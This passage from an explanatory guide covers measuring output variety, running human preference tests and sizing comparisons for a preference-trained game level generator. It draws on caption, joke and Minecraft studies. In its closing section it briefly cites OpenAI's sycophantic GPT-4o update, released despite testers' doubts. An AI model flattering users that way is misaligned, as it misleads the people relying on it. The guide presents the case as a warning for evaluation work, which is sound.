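In the earlier example with levels A, B and C, the generator initially made all three equally often, so the effective number was 3. Training with β = 1 reduced it to 2.1. With β = 0.25 it fell to 1.04, so players would see almost nothing but A.

Real levels are rarely identical, so the team has to measure how different they are. It could calculate the average share of tiles that differ between two levels and compare the routes a simulated player takes through them. For text, Zhang and colleagues measured how many different phrases a set of captions contains and how far apart the captions are in meaning. Human captions scored about 0.75 for variety of meaning whether they ranked high or low, which was higher than any model's captions. Best-of-N reduced the original model's variety, but DPO raised it considerably, so training on preferences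 doesn't always make outputs more alike. DPO perhaps had this effect because its training data contained many different human captions for each cartoon.

A model can repeat itself often without the repetition being visible in any single output. Ajayi and Mitra cite a 2023 study by Sophie Jentzsch and Kristian Kersting in which 90% of 1,008 jokes from ChatGPT followed 25 templates. In *HumorGen*, the AI judge's ranking also narrowed the range of jokes. The character that specialised in wordplay wrote 17% of the candidates, but only 5% of the preferred jokes in the DPO data and 31% of the rejected ones. The studio's shopkeeper, if trained on these labels, would learn to avoid puns, even though 60% of the players in the earlier example like them best.

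A generator that places tiles at random would also get a high variety score, so the team should compare the trained generator's score with the scores of the starting generator and of levels made by the studio's designers. It should also show players ten levels from each generator and ask which set they would rather keep playing. Comparing sets can give a different result from comparing single outputs. For example, Best-of-N captions did well as a group but badly when GPT-4 compared only the best caption from each side, which suggests that the reward model had picked many decent captions and few outstanding ones.

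### Tasks that only people can score

In the MineRL BASALT contests of 2021 and 2022, teams trained programs to do four tasks in *Minecraft*: find a cave, make a waterfall and take a scenic picture of it, build an animal pen in a village, and build a house in the village's style. The organisers provided recordings of people doing the tasks but no reward function. To score the entries, people watched videos of two programs attempting the same task and chose the one that did better. A rating system similar to Elo turned their choices into a ranking.

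The 2022 contest included videos of human players in the comparisons, and raters strongly preferred the human players to the programs. Comparing the programs only with each other would not have shown how far the winner was from human play. The studio team should therefore compare its trained generator with human designers as well as with the starting generator.

The result also depends on which human work is used for comparison. In the caption study, GPT-4 Turbo chose GPT-4o's captions over mid-ranked human captions 87% of the time, but over the top ten human captions only 45% of the time. If the team wants to know whether generated levels could replace ordinary levels in its next game, it should compare them with designers' levels picked at random from its last game. Comparing them with rejected drafts would make the generator look better than it is.

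### Testing the generator with new players

The players who labelled the training data shouldn't judge the result, because the generator may have learned their particular habits. The team should recruit new players from the same intended audience, including people who have stopped playing. These players shouldn't know where a level came from, and they should see the levels in random order.

The number of comparisons depends on how small a difference the team wants to detect. Suppose it wants an 80% chance of detecting a true win rate of p, and accepts a 5% risk of finding a difference when there is none. It then needs about

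n = ((0.98 + 0.84 × √(p × (1 − p))) / (p − 0.5))²

comparisons. This gives about 780 for a win rate of 55%, 194 for 60% and 47 for 70%. Five pairs per match-up, as in *HumorGen*, would reveal only an overwhelming difference.

The formula assumes that the comparisons are independent, but someone who dislikes ice levels will mark down every one of them. If each player makes 15 comparisons and the correlation between one player's answers is 0.05, the team needs 1 + 14 × 0.05 = 1.7 times as many comparisons, or about 1,330. Testing against both the starting generator's levels and the designers' levels takes 2,660 comparisons, nearly as many as the 3,000 training labels. If players make 15 comparisons an hour and are paid $16 an hour, this takes 177 hours and costs about $2,800. The team should also use many different levels from each source, or it will learn only about the few it picked.

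An overall win rate of 55% could mean that experienced players choose the new levels 75% of the time and beginners 35% of the time, if the two groups are the same size. The team should report the results for each group separately. With half of the 1,330 comparisons in each group, it could detect a win rate of about 57% in either one.

Using AI judges for this test would save money, but *HumorRank* (Ajayi and Mitra, 2026) found that no AI judge was reliable on humor by default. Some gave different jokes nearly the same score, and others favored long jokes or jokes written by models from their own family. With a more detailed prompt, two AI judges ranked nine models in almost the same order, but this doesn't show that people would rank them that way. AI judges can help the team decide which versions to test with players.

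Finally, the team needs players' judgments after longer use. It could give half the players the new generator and half the old one for two weeks, then ask how much they enjoyed the game and whether they want to continue. It could also count how many keep playing after the team stops paying them. This would reveal repetition that players can't notice in a single comparison, and levels that are exciting at first but soon tiring.

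### Deciding what to do next

Before the test, the team should write down which results would stop the release. OpenAI released its sycophantic GPT-4o update despite testers' doubts because the other results looked good, and a studio with a deadline could make the same mistake.

| Result | Response |
|---|---|
| The score rises, but players prefer levels from an earlier copy of the generator | Stop training and go back to the earlier copy |
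| The new levels win about half their comparisons with the starting generator's | Keep the starting generator, and test the reward model on the new levels |
| The reward model gives high scores to a kind of level that players dislike | Collect labels for such levels and retrain the reward model |
| Players enjoy single levels but get bored with the set | Ask about sets of levels, and try a larger β |
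| Beginners and experienced players disagree | Train separate rewards, or decide whose enjoyment counts |
| Players choose the new levels but give up the game sooner | Change the question |

The third and last rows can look alike because both combine a high score with unhappy players. To tell them apart, the team should ask the new players the original question, such as which level was more fun, and compare their answers with the reward model's predictions. If they differ, the reward model has made mistakes that more labels can correct. If they match but players still abandon the game, the reward model has learned what the team asked about, and another 3,000 answers to the same question won't help.
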